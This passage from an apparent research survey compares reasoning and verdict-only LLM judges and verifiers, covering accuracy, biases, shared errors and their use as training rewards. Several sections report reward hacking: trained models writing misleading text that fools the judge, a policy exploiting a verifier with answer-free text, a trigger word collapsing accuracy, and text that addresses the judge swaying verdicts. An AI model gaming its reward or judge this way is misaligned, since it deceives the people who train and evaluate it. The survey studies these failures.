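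The small model alone is worse than a vote on all three mathematics sets. Combining it with the vote adds between about 0.5 and 2.5 points, for 2% more compute. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so 2.5 points is less than one problem, though the gain appears on all four sets.

### The comparison with Heimdall

Montgomery and colleagues compared this with Heimdall, a generative verifier that Shi and Jin trained from the same R1-distilled Qwen-32B. Heimdall writes a long chain of reasoning about each solution and also used pessimistic verification. Generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem takes 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. Scoring them with the small model takes 0.04 × 10¹⁶, and checking each once with Heimdall takes 3.1 × 10¹⁶. In Singhi and colleagues' terms, Heimdall's λ is about 1.5.

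At equal compute, the small model with voting does better up to 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, enough for about 35 unchecked solutions. Beyond that, Heimdall with two checks per solution does better. On one H100 graphics processor, the crossover comes at 22.5 minutes.

The paper's most striking result is a 15.3-point lead over Heimdall on AIME 2025 at a limit of 13.8 minutes. This lead mostly measures the value of having 16 solutions to choose from instead of one, and is weak evidence about the quality of Heimdall's checks. By the published timings, generating one solution and checking it twice takes 825 seconds (13.8 minutes), and the other method can generate 16 solutions in that time. At 15.7 minutes, Heimdall has time for about four solutions, and the lead falls to 2.8 points. The small increase in time is enough because the processor works on several solutions at once, so four take hardly longer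 than one.

Comparisons that measure the budget in arithmetic operations are fairer. Heimdall trails by 6.1 points at a budget that covers about eight unchecked solutions and by 2.5 points at one that covers 16. The gap shrinks as the budget grows, which agrees with what Singhi and colleagues found.

### Newer models and other kinds of answer

All these solvers date from 2024 or early 2025. A stronger solver needs less help from a verifier but also works better as a verifier. TIR-Judge's results on AIME suggest that the first effect can outweigh the second, because that judge did no better than a majority vote once the generator was strong.

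Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, repeated the comparison with Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, which are newer but still small. Their verifier rewrites a solution as a series of justified steps, has judges check each step, and either certifies the answer or declines. On 100 GPQA questions, it certified 35% of its attempts, and 87.6% of those answers were right. The same number of output tokens is enough to generate eight solutions per question. On the 35 questions where those solutions agreed most, the majority answer was right 82.9% of the time. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so either method could be the more accurate one.

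That budget also favors the verifier, which reads far more text than it writes. If input tokens count as much as output tokens, the verifier's budget is enough to generate 19 solutions. Voting over 30 solutions, which takes about one and a half times that budget, answered 41% of the questions, and 92.7% of those answers were correct.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the verifier earlier, while the model is still writing. One score estimates whether the next step is correct, and another estimates whether the solution can still succeed. The method accepts a proposed step with a probability that depends on both scores, tries up to five proposals, and then takes a majority vote among the finished solutions. It had higher average accuracy than the alternatives and generated fewer tokens, but the token count covers only the model that writes the solutions.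 In the main experiment, that model has 1.5 billion parameters and each of the two scoring models has about 7 billion, so the method may well use more compute overall.

A majority vote also needs short answers that a program can compare, such as multiple-choice letters or AIME's whole numbers. Gupta and colleagues note that free-form mathematical answers first have to be grouped by meaning, which can introduce errors. Two correct programs or proofs may have no line in common, so a program can't count them as votes for the same answer. For such tasks, *V1* (2026) has the model compare its own solutions in pairs, which beat scoring them one at a time at the same budget. Verdicts can still be put to a vote for any kind of answer, but voting can entrench a systematic mistake. In proof checking, Nie and colleagues found that their structured search for errors did at least as well as voting at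 every token budget they tried. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), voting lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on one task of checking altered solutions from 76% to 32%.

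## Errors that remain after the judge has reasoned

Voting mainly removes errors that vary from run to run, so errors with more persistent causes remain. A judge may pick the right answer for a bad reason and then fail on a similar pair. It may lack a fact that settles the question, and irrelevant features of the answers can sway it. Every available judge may also make the same mistake. These causes overlap with errors from earlier sections, such as approving unjustified proof steps and preferring the more elaborate answer.

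### The right verdict for the wrong reason

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared how often models reach the right result through bad reasoning when solving problems and when judging answers. On competition mathematics, models hardly ever reached a right answer through invalid reasoning. On HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs for which experts chose the better answer and explained why, models often chose the same answer as the experts but gave a flawed critique.

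Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how well judges' reasons match the experts' reasons. They sampled 250 pairs from each of HelpSteer3's four domains. GPT-5 broke each expert's explanation into separate, specific points, and the researchers kept the pairs with three to seven points. The judge lists its five main reasons before its verdict. Another model then matches these to the expert's points and scores each match from 0 to 1, with no reason or point used twice. "Rationale consistency" is the average share of the expert's points that the judge found:

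$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

N is the number of pairs. For pair k, Sₖ is the total score of the best set of matches, and Hₖ is the number of expert points. A reason that describes a problem only vaguely scores zero.

In one example, a user wants advertisements for a product called "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters. Answer A leaves out the name and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini correctly chose B. o3 noticed both faults and matched three of the expert's four points. o3-mini matched none of them. It praised B's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", but didn't check the length of either answer.

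In a comparison of 19 models, o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap relative to Gemini 3 Pro. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. This may understate their reasoning, because a valid reason that the expert didn't mention gets no credit, and a judge's five reasons can't cover an expert's seven points. It is also unclear how closely a second expert would match the first. The differences between models are more informative than the absolute scores, and they barely changed when a different model did the matching.

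In these preference pairs, a judge can find something to praise in either answer. On a hard mathematics pair, a judge that solves the problem has a good reason for its choice almost automatically, so scoring the reason probably matters most when the judge can't solve the problem. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gives judges a deliberately incomplete record and also scores the reason for each objection, because judges often object for the wrong reason.

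### Rewarding the reasons

Training on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasons worse. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it lowered rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1%. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. A reward based only on the verdict gives the judge no credit for the extra work of checking the evidence.

Their alternative multiplies two rewards:

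$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{reasons}}, \qquad R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{matched}} P_k$$

The verdict reward is 1 or 0. H is the number of expert points, k is the position of a matched reason in the judge's list, and Pₖ is the share of the first k reasons that match. For example, if the expert made four points and the judge matches two of them, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42 when the matches are the judge's first and third reasons, but only (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16 when they are its fourth and fifth. The judge therefore gets a higher reward by putting its best reasons first. A wrong verdict gets no reward, whatever the reasons.

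This reward also lets GRPO train the model when every sampled verdict is correct, because the better-argued judgments get positive advantages and the others get negative ones. Rewarding only the reasons didn't work because the model gave verdicts that contradicted them.

The method needs experts' explanations, which are expensive. DeCert, by Guiquan Sun and colleagues, does without them. It treats the judge's explanation as an argument and scores it on three qualities:

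- Soundness is whether the answers support each claim and each conclusion follows from its premises. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
- Coverage is how many of the important differences between the answers the explanation addresses. Another model lists these differences without seeing the judge's explanation.
- Decision support is whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict, even if every criterion that the explanation leaves out favors the other answer.

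The overall quality is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another.

Decision support scores depend on the method's assumptions. For code and science, DeCert gives correctness a weight of 0.40, instruction following 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose an explanation proves only that A is right and B is wrong. In the worst case, B wins on the other three criteria, so the balance is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 and the score is (1 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.40. On a hard pair, that proof should settle the comparison, so weights meant for general preferences may penalize the explanation one wants.

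To turn the scores into training data, DeCert samples eight judgments per pair and ranks any judgment with a correct verdict above any with a wrong one. When all eight verdicts are correct, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring explanations form a training pair if their scores differ enough. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs used for direct preference optimization came from such cases.

The table compares both methods with training the same models on verdicts alone:

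| Method and model | RM-Bench: verdicts only | RM-Bench: with reasons | JudgeBench: verdicts only | JudgeBench: with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reasons, Qwen3-14B | 83.6 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Expert reasons, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 | 87.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| DeCert, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3 | 67.0 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| DeCert, Qwen3-8B | 73.5 | 76.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

All eight comparisons favor supervising the reasons. On JudgeBench, both gains from expert reasons are larger than sampling error, though only barely for the 30B model. DeCert's gains on JudgeBench are 12 and 13 pairs out of 350, both within sampling error. The Qwen version did not improve on the mathematics pairs.

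(Wang and colleagues present their 82.0% as the best result on JudgeBench, ahead of 81.0% for another judge, GRAM-R². But the 81.0% is a plain average of four category scores. Counting every pair equally, as for their own models, gives GRAM-R² 84.9%.)

DeCert helps partly by making the judge more consistent when the answers swap places. On HelpSteer3, training raised Qwen3-8B's two-order accuracy from 53.6% to 62.9% and cut its flip rate from 32.1% to 18.6%. Together, these changes imply that average single-order accuracy rose by only about 2.5 points. The same calculation gives about 8 points for Llama, so that judge improved more at identifying the better answer.

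The explanations improved more clearly. Guiquan Sun and colleagues edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point and checked whether the explanation changed with it. The share of cases in which the Qwen judge repeated a claim that was no longer true fell from 30.5% before training to 7.3% after.

A judge's explanation may be sound without being what produced the verdict. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. Cutting its reasoning short at various points hardly changed the answer on 18 of the 40 tasks, so the model had apparently reached its answer before it started to reason. A judge may behave differently from a small model solving puzzles. Better training has improved the reasons judges give,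 but it is still uncertain whether judges rely on them.

### Errors that judges share

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. *OSReward* (Qiushi Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with computer-use agents, which carry out tasks by operating websites and applications. Each of 27 verifier models read an agent's written record and its last five screenshots, then decided whether the task had succeeded. People labeled all 1,019 attempts, 43% of which had succeeded.

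The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. On 284 difficult attempts, most of which had divided the human annotators, it scored 69.7%. Always answering "failed" would have scored about the same, because 70% of those attempts had failed.

A majority vote of the top three judges scored only about a point higher than the best one alone. If three judges were each right 89.5% of the time and their errors were unrelated, a vote would reach 97%. Agreement between the top judges was about 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two judges with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would reach about 0.63, and both would be wrong on about 1% of attempts. A kappa of 0.71 implies that both are wrong on roughly 3%. Choosing judges from different companies barely helps, since agreement was only slightly higher within a model family than across families.

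At least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict on 99% of the attempts. Qiushi Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the judges have the information and the problem is knowing which one to trust. The figure is less encouraging than it looks, because if one judge always accepted and another always rejected, one of them would be right on every attempt. Two real judges come close to this. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of the successes, and one strict judge rejected 92.2% of the failures, so at least one of them was right on more than 95% of the attempts.

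In two thirds of the errors, the judge accepted a task that the agent hadn't finished. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the written record of its thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judges saw changed 5% to 7%. Rerunning the same judge on the same input, with random sampling, changed 6% to 9%. Overall accuracy stayed about the same across runs, but anyone who uses the verdicts as training labels gets a different set of labels each time.

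More thinking helped the weaker judges most:

| Judge | Settings compared | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Thinking off and on | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Thinking off and on | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Very high and maximum effort | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very high and maximum effort | 0.4 |

The researchers conclude that the benefit shrinks as judges get stronger. The results fit that conclusion, but the comparison is uneven because the Claude models were already thinking hard in the lower setting, and the difference for Opus is only about four attempts. GPT-5.5 gained 1.4 points from medium to very high effort, a small gain compared with what thinking added on JudgeBench. Solving the problem is less useful here because the judge has to establish what happened on someone else's computer.

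Training can change a judge's typical error. OS-Shepherd, a 9-billion-parameter model, was trained on 96,600 judgments on which nearly all of a group of strong judges agreed, and then with GRPO on about 3,100 attempts, mostly failures that looked like successes. On the difficult attempts, it recognized 57.6% of failures, up from 14.1%, but accepted 66.3% of successes, down from 97.7%. Its balanced accuracy rose by 6 points, which means much of the change was a stricter standard. The method can't be expected to remove errors the strong judges share, because an attempt that fools all of them passes the agreement filter with the wrong label.

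### Missing facts and missing evidence

Early reasoning judges gained little on JudgeBench's knowledge pairs. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) shows what happens when a judge can look up the facts it lacks. Small models judged short factual answers, first from memory and then with three retrieved texts. These are their accuracies on PopQA, which had the largest gains of the four question sets:

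| Judge | Qwen-8B's answers: from memory | With retrieval | Llama-70B's answers: from memory | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B | 47 | 84 | 60 | 75 |
| Qwen-8B | 44 | 88 | 61 | 77 |
| Qwen-14B | 65 | 88 | 66 | 77 |
| Llama-8B | 68 | 88 | 64 | 77 |

Without retrieval, Qwen-8B did worst when judging its own answers, scoring 24 points below Llama-8B. With retrieval, they tied. A model that has learned something false will both include it in an answer and accept it as a judge, but a retrieved document can correct the mistake during judging. Retrieval also made the judges nearly equal, much as a reference answer did for decision models on JudgeBench.

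The gains were smaller on the stronger generator's answers. On the other three question sets, the gains were mostly between 5 and 25 points. These results are for single short answers. Retrieval may help less on a hard pair, where the missing fact can be one step in a long argument and the judge first has to work out what to look up.

Using a more expensive judge doesn't make up for missing evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges on text that was supposed to follow a source document, with and without showing them the source. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but all three had a balanced accuracy between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it.

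Reasoning can't close that gap, as one example shows. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had found didn't include the cost. A judge that read only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the judge could also see the passages, it pointed out that one of them listed a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors it found with the full text. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false objections from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. For news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added, presumably because the judge objected to harmless differences. A reference helped on questions with a single answer, which is consistent with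 the results on hard pairs.

A judge can fail to use evidence that is in its input. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. Each of its 472 pairs consists of an agent's work and a copy with one planted error: 140 in the reasoning, 132 in the use of tools and 200 in the final report. The judge scores the two versions separately and succeeds if the original gets the higher score.

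The best scores were 45.7% on reasoning errors, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on reports. A judge that gave random scores without ties would get 50%. Ties count as failures, and a judge that misses the error will often give both versions the same score, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that the judge preferred the damaged versions. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on reasoning errors, almost certainly because nearly all its pairs were ties.

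GPT-5.4 noticed 10 of 11 structural errors in tool use but only 20 of 54 "groundedness" errors, which require the judge to check the work against the evidence. When judges scored individual steps instead of the whole record, GPT-5.4 rose from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%. Some errors, such as drifting off the topic, were easier to see in the whole work. On these long records, asking for written reasoning before the scores has so far helped less than narrowing what the judge reads. Its effects were mixed, and it helped mainly when strong judges graded final reports with a rubric.

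### Position, length, authority and self-preference

Researchers measure bias by changing something that shouldn't matter and counting how many verdicts change. Jayarao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B on RewardBench pairs, with thinking off and on. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same:

| Change | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
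| Making the wrong answer longer | 73.9 | 83.5 |
| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Naming a model or a human expert as the author | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence about one assistant | 89.2 | 93.8 |

With thinking, the judge changed fewer verdicts in every row. The last row serves as a baseline, because any added text can change a close decision. Naming the author had no visible effect beyond that baseline, and the claim about popular opinion raised the share of changed verdicts by only 2 or 3 points above it.

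How much thinking reduces position bias depends on the subject. With thinking, consistency rose from 76.4% to 96.4% on reasoning pairs but stayed at 95.3% on ordinary chat. A judge that has worked out the answer relies less on irrelevant cues, so thinking probably reduces bias mostly by making the judge more certain.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found the same link between certainty and bias in decision models. In most of their tests, a cue reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 60%, and 3% of those above 90%. They compared eight decision models with two language models from 2024 and five from 2026. To separate bias from random variation, they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they sent the same prompt twice.

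The newer language models show almost no position bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6% of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37% and 21% for the two older language models and up to 24% for the decision models. Long reasoning can't fully explain the improvement, since only two of the five newer judges had to reason before answering, both at low effort. The other three wrote a short explanation.

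GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five newer judges penalized it, so adding filler to the better answer made them choose the worse one more often. The decision models also penalized fake citations. Their typical accuracy was 66% without a citation, 81% with one on the worse answer, and 41% with one on the better answer. Distrusting an invented source is reasonable, but the verdict then depends on the citation instead of the content. The newer language models reacted to citations and emotional tone about as strongly as the older ones. Many of the test pairs differ only in clarity or in what people prefer, so the effects on hard pairs could be smaller.

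False appeals to authority can also mislead judges that reason at length. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added such appeals to incorrect answers. Reasoning models stayed fairly accurate on preference pairs but were more easily misled on factual questions. On one chemistry question, DeepSeek-R1 first reached the correct judgment, then abandoned it in favor of the cited claim. Longer reasoning can help a judge question a citation, but it can also lead the judge to abandon a correct verdict when it is uncertain about the facts. Text in an answer that addresses the judge directly can also change verdicts.

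There is less evidence on self-preference. Lukassen and colleagues left it out because decision models write no answers of their own. Jayarao and colleagues only attached names to answers. Tu and colleagues' results and the PopQA scores both suggest that much of self-preference comes from knowledge gaps shared by the judge and the answering model, which retrieval can reduce. A proper test would have one model judge its own answers and equally difficult answers from another model, with thinking off and on.

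## Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

A bias or a gap in knowledge lowers a judge's score on a fixed test set by a few points. It can do much more harm when the judge supplies the reward for training another model, because training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake.

Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and a judge gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. One judge makes random errors on 10% of the answers. Right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so training still favors right answers. A second judge errs only by accepting wrong answers that contain a certain phrase. If 2% of the answers contain the phrase and half of those are wrong, this judge is 99% accurate. But answers with the phrase always earn 1, while the others earn 0.5 on average. Training therefore makes the phrase more common, and once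 every answer contains it, the judge accepts everything.

Experiments show the same contrast. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. An error that the model can't learn to trigger mostly slows training down. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score on MATH500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing a particular word cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

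The answers also change during training, so a judge's accuracy on earlier answers may not hold for later ones. Zhou and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to get harder to catch as the model writing them gets stronger.

### Judges that train story writers

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov compared reasoning and verdict-only judges as sources of reward in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). The task was creative writing, which has no answer key, so they first built a reference judge. They trained Qwen3-32B to give verdicts without reasoning on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using the votes each story had received as the label. On new pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time.

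The reference judge then labeled about 21,800 more pairs to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The verdict-only judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning on the labels, and the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge more often than the verdict-only judge did.

Each judge then trained a story-writing model by online DPO. The model writes two stories for a prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and training makes the preferred story more likely. The next stories come from the updated model. The reference judge compared stories from different stages of training, and Raychev and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead of d points implies a win rate of

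$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The table shows how much higher the best rating was under a verdict-only judge than under a reasoning judge of the same size, and the win rate this gap implies.

| Story-writing model | Judge | Verdict-only judge's lead | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 69% |
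| 4B | 8B | +41 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 85% |

Training with the verdict-only judge produced the better model in seven of the eight settings, although that judge was less accurate in all eight. Five of those leads exceed the uncertainty in the ratings. That uncertainty doesn't include variation between training runs.

More training could also make a reasoning judge a worse source of reward. The 4B reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps of GRPO and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better story writer. When a fully trained 4B reasoning judge provided the reward, the story writer's rating from the reference judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 over the next 140 steps. Over the same steps, its rating from the judge providing the reward rose from 1,808 to 1,971.

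Accuracy still has some effect. Training the 4B judges raised the peak rating of the story writers for both kinds of judge. Without that training, the reasoning judge produced the higher peak, 542 compared with 476. This is the cleanest test of reasoning in the study, since both judges are the same untrained model with thinking on or off. The non-reasoning judge does better only after the two judges go through different kinds of training, so the training method may explain the reversal.

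### A bonus that cancels out

The reasoning judges' training included a bonus for consistency between the two orders. A correct judgment earned 1 point, plus another if most of the judge's verdicts were correct in each order. Raychev and colleagues found that this bonus had almost no effect on training.

GRPO compares judgments of the same pair in the same order. Within such a group, either every correct judgment gets the bonus or none does. Let a be 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be 2 with the bonus and 1 without it. Each reward is then c × a, so the group's mean and standard deviation are also c times as large, and c drops out of the advantage:

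$$\frac{c\,a_i - c\,\bar a}{c\,s_a} = \frac{a_i - \bar a}{s_a}$$

With 6 correct judgments out of 8, for example, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73 whether a correct judgment earns 1 or 2. (In practice, GRPO adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so the cancellation is not quite exact.)

The bonus wouldn't cancel without the division by the standard deviation, which some versions of GRPO drop. But the bonus would then double the weight of pairs that the judge already gets right in both orders, which are probably not the ones it most needs to learn from. The order-consistency reward that Whitehouse and colleagues tried for J1 doesn't cancel, because it can change which judgments in a group earn a reward.

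### The reference judge may decide the result

The reference judge in the story experiment is itself a verdict-only Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning. The verdict-only judges may therefore share its quirks. If they do, the story writers trained with them would score well partly by appealing to those quirks.

A small follow-up supports this suspicion. A different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings, both with a 4B story writer. The reference judge's ratings imply that the writer trained with the verdict-only judge should win 69% of the comparisons with 4B judges and 82% with 14B judges. It won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40 respectively, or 52.5% overall, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%. A noisy second judge would pull the result toward 50%, but the verdict-only writer's lead may also be largely specific to the reference judge. Its stories could also be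 repetitive despite their high ratings. When the judge and writer were both 4B models, 94% of them opened with the same line.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale ran a similar experiment with the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b as the reference and got the opposite result. The table shows how well their judges agreed with the reference, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

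| Judge | Agreement on fixed data | Reference's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only, 14B | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| Verdict-only, 14B, with the reference's criteria | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| Reasoning, GRPO only, 8B | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| Reasoning, imitation then GRPO, 4B | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| Reasoning, imitation then GRPO, 8B | 89.3 | Keep rising |

Agreement on fixed data didn't predict which judges would work. The 4B reasoning judge succeeded despite having the lowest agreement in the table, while the judge with the highest agreement failed. The successful judges had all learned to imitate the reference's reasoning. In both studies, the judges trained to work most like the reference did best.

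The trained models got their high scores because they had learned to write misleading text that fooled the reference judge too. One of them, based on the small Llama-3.1-8B, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. That result also weakens a finding in favor of supervising a judge's reasons, because the finding relies on the same part of Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues used their judge trained on experts' reasons as a reward, and the resulting model improved by 7% there.

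Training with reasoning judges also took a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs to train the model and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. Judging answers in pairs instead of one at a time took roughly six times as long.

### Mathematics with an answer key

In mathematics, researchers can measure a trained model's accuracy against known answers, so the result doesn't depend on a reference judge. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with verifiers that compared its final answer with the answer key. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and a small reasoning model rechecked those the program rejected.

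Fine-tuning the small model made it a better verifier on fixed data. It recognized 62% of the correct answers that the program had rejected, up from 49%, and was right more often when it accepted an answer. But the model trained with it averaged 55.6% on six mathematics tests, compared with 57.3% for the model trained with the original version and 55.0% for the one trained with the program alone. After about 450 training steps, the fine-tuned verifier was accepting text from the model that contained no real answer.

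A verdict-only verifier didn't have this problem. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of the true one throughout training. It was also twice as large and more accurate, so the comparison doesn't show that the lack of reasoning protected it. The original small model also wrote out its reasoning, yet the model in training didn't exploit it.

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a verifier's accuracy on fixed data can predict how well it trains a model. The test set has 2,530 solutions to university-level science and engineering problems, and a verifier must reject those that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Verifiers that did better on this set also trained better models, and their accuracy explained over 92% of the variation in the trained models' scores. The verifiers were given the correct final answer, which leaves less room for error. A fixed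 test is probably most useful when, like this one, it contains the errors that training would otherwise reward.

### StepWiser: choosing which solutions to learn from

In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that reasons about each step of a mathematical solution before rating it good or bad. To label a step, they had a model finish the solution 16 times from that point and counted how often it reached the right answer. In one version, a step is bad if it lowers the success rate too much.

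They also trained verdict-only judges with both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, which separates the effect of reasoning from that of the training method. These are the scores on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step:

| Step judge | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only, supervised fine-tuning | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Verdict-only, GRPO | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Reasoning, GRPO | 36.2 | 60.5 |

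GRPO helped at both model sizes. Reasoning added only 2 points at 1.5B but almost 13 at 7B. A model probably needs some skill at mathematics before it benefits much from reasoning about a step.

Xiong and colleagues tested whether the better judge also produced a better model. They had a 7B model write several solutions per problem and kept those with the right final answer. The judge then picked the solution whose steps it rated highest, and the model learned to imitate it. Before this training, the model averaged 60.1% on two mathematics tests. After training, it averaged 60.9% with solutions chosen by final answer alone, 61.9% with the best verdict-only judge, and 63.0% with the best version of StepWiser.

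The last gain is within sampling error, though all three versions of StepWiser did better than all three verdict-only judges. The gain is also small compared with the difference in judging accuracy. The verdict-only judges in this test were trained by supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. It also doesn't show how well the judge would work as an online reward. The solutions existed before the judge scored them and all had the right answer, so the model had no chance to learn to exploit the judge's errors.

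Labeling the steps took about 14 days on eight A100 processors and training the judge took another five, or about 3,600 processor-hours in all.

*ScalePRM* (2025) used reasoning step judges as online rewards in mathematics, and the models in training learned to exploit them. The best results came from using the judge's step rewards only where they agreed with the outcome of the whole solution.

### Rewards from a single pass

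A judge that writes nothing can also be a good reward for correctness. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a 26-billion-parameter decision model built by their company, FuturixAI. It reads a problem and a solution without the correct answer and returns the probability p that the final answer is right. It does this with the two options in each order, and the reward is an adjusted version of the average:

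$$r = \sigma\big(1.036\,\text{logit}(p) - 0.556\big), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The two constants come from 1,024 labeled solutions by other models and correct the decision model's overconfidence. A probability of 80%, for example, becomes a reward of 0.71.

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B by GRPO on 5,584 mathematics problems, changing only the reward. These are its scores on MATH500 after 100 steps:

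| Reward | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 |
| Verdict-only judge, same base model as the decision model | 75.5 |
| Decision model | 76.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 |

The random reward is an important control because Qwen models sometimes improve at mathematics even when the reward carries no information. Here that effect was small. The decision model did as well as the answer key, with a 95% interval for the difference of −1.8 to +1.5 points. The trained model also showed no sign of exploiting the decision model, since the average reward never exceeded the true accuracy.

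The decision model was clearly a better judge of these solutions than the ordinary verdict-only judge. Its average calibration error was 7 percentage points versus 14, and it ranked right answers above wrong ones more often. Yet the model trained with it scored only 1.3 points higher, which is within the noise. One reason for the small difference is that in 57% of the groups, all eight solutions were right or all were wrong, so neither judge could rank a right answer above a wrong one.

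After 50 training steps on 1,758 problems that it had mostly failed, the model scored 74.1% with the decision model's reward, which here included partial credit for good steps, and 75.3% with the answer key. That difference is also within the noise, but a plausible cause is the smaller gap between the decision model's rewards for right and wrong answers. Right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, whereas the answer key gives 1 and 0. This version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a smaller gap makes each update weaker.

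Scoring 256 solutions took 146 seconds of each 340-second training step, on a separate processor. On the hard problems, with partial credit for every solution, a step took about 13.5 minutes, compared with 4 minutes with the answer key. A judge that writes several long critiques of each solution would take much longer.

Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each condition only once, and the judge is 15 times larger than the model it trained. They also didn't try a reasoning judge as the reward. A reasoning judge might do better on harder questions, since the decision model gets only 78% of JudgeBench's pairs right, far fewer than the best reasoning judges. A direct test would train the same model on hard problems twice with the same judge, once with the judge's thinking on and once with it off, and use the answer key only to score the results.
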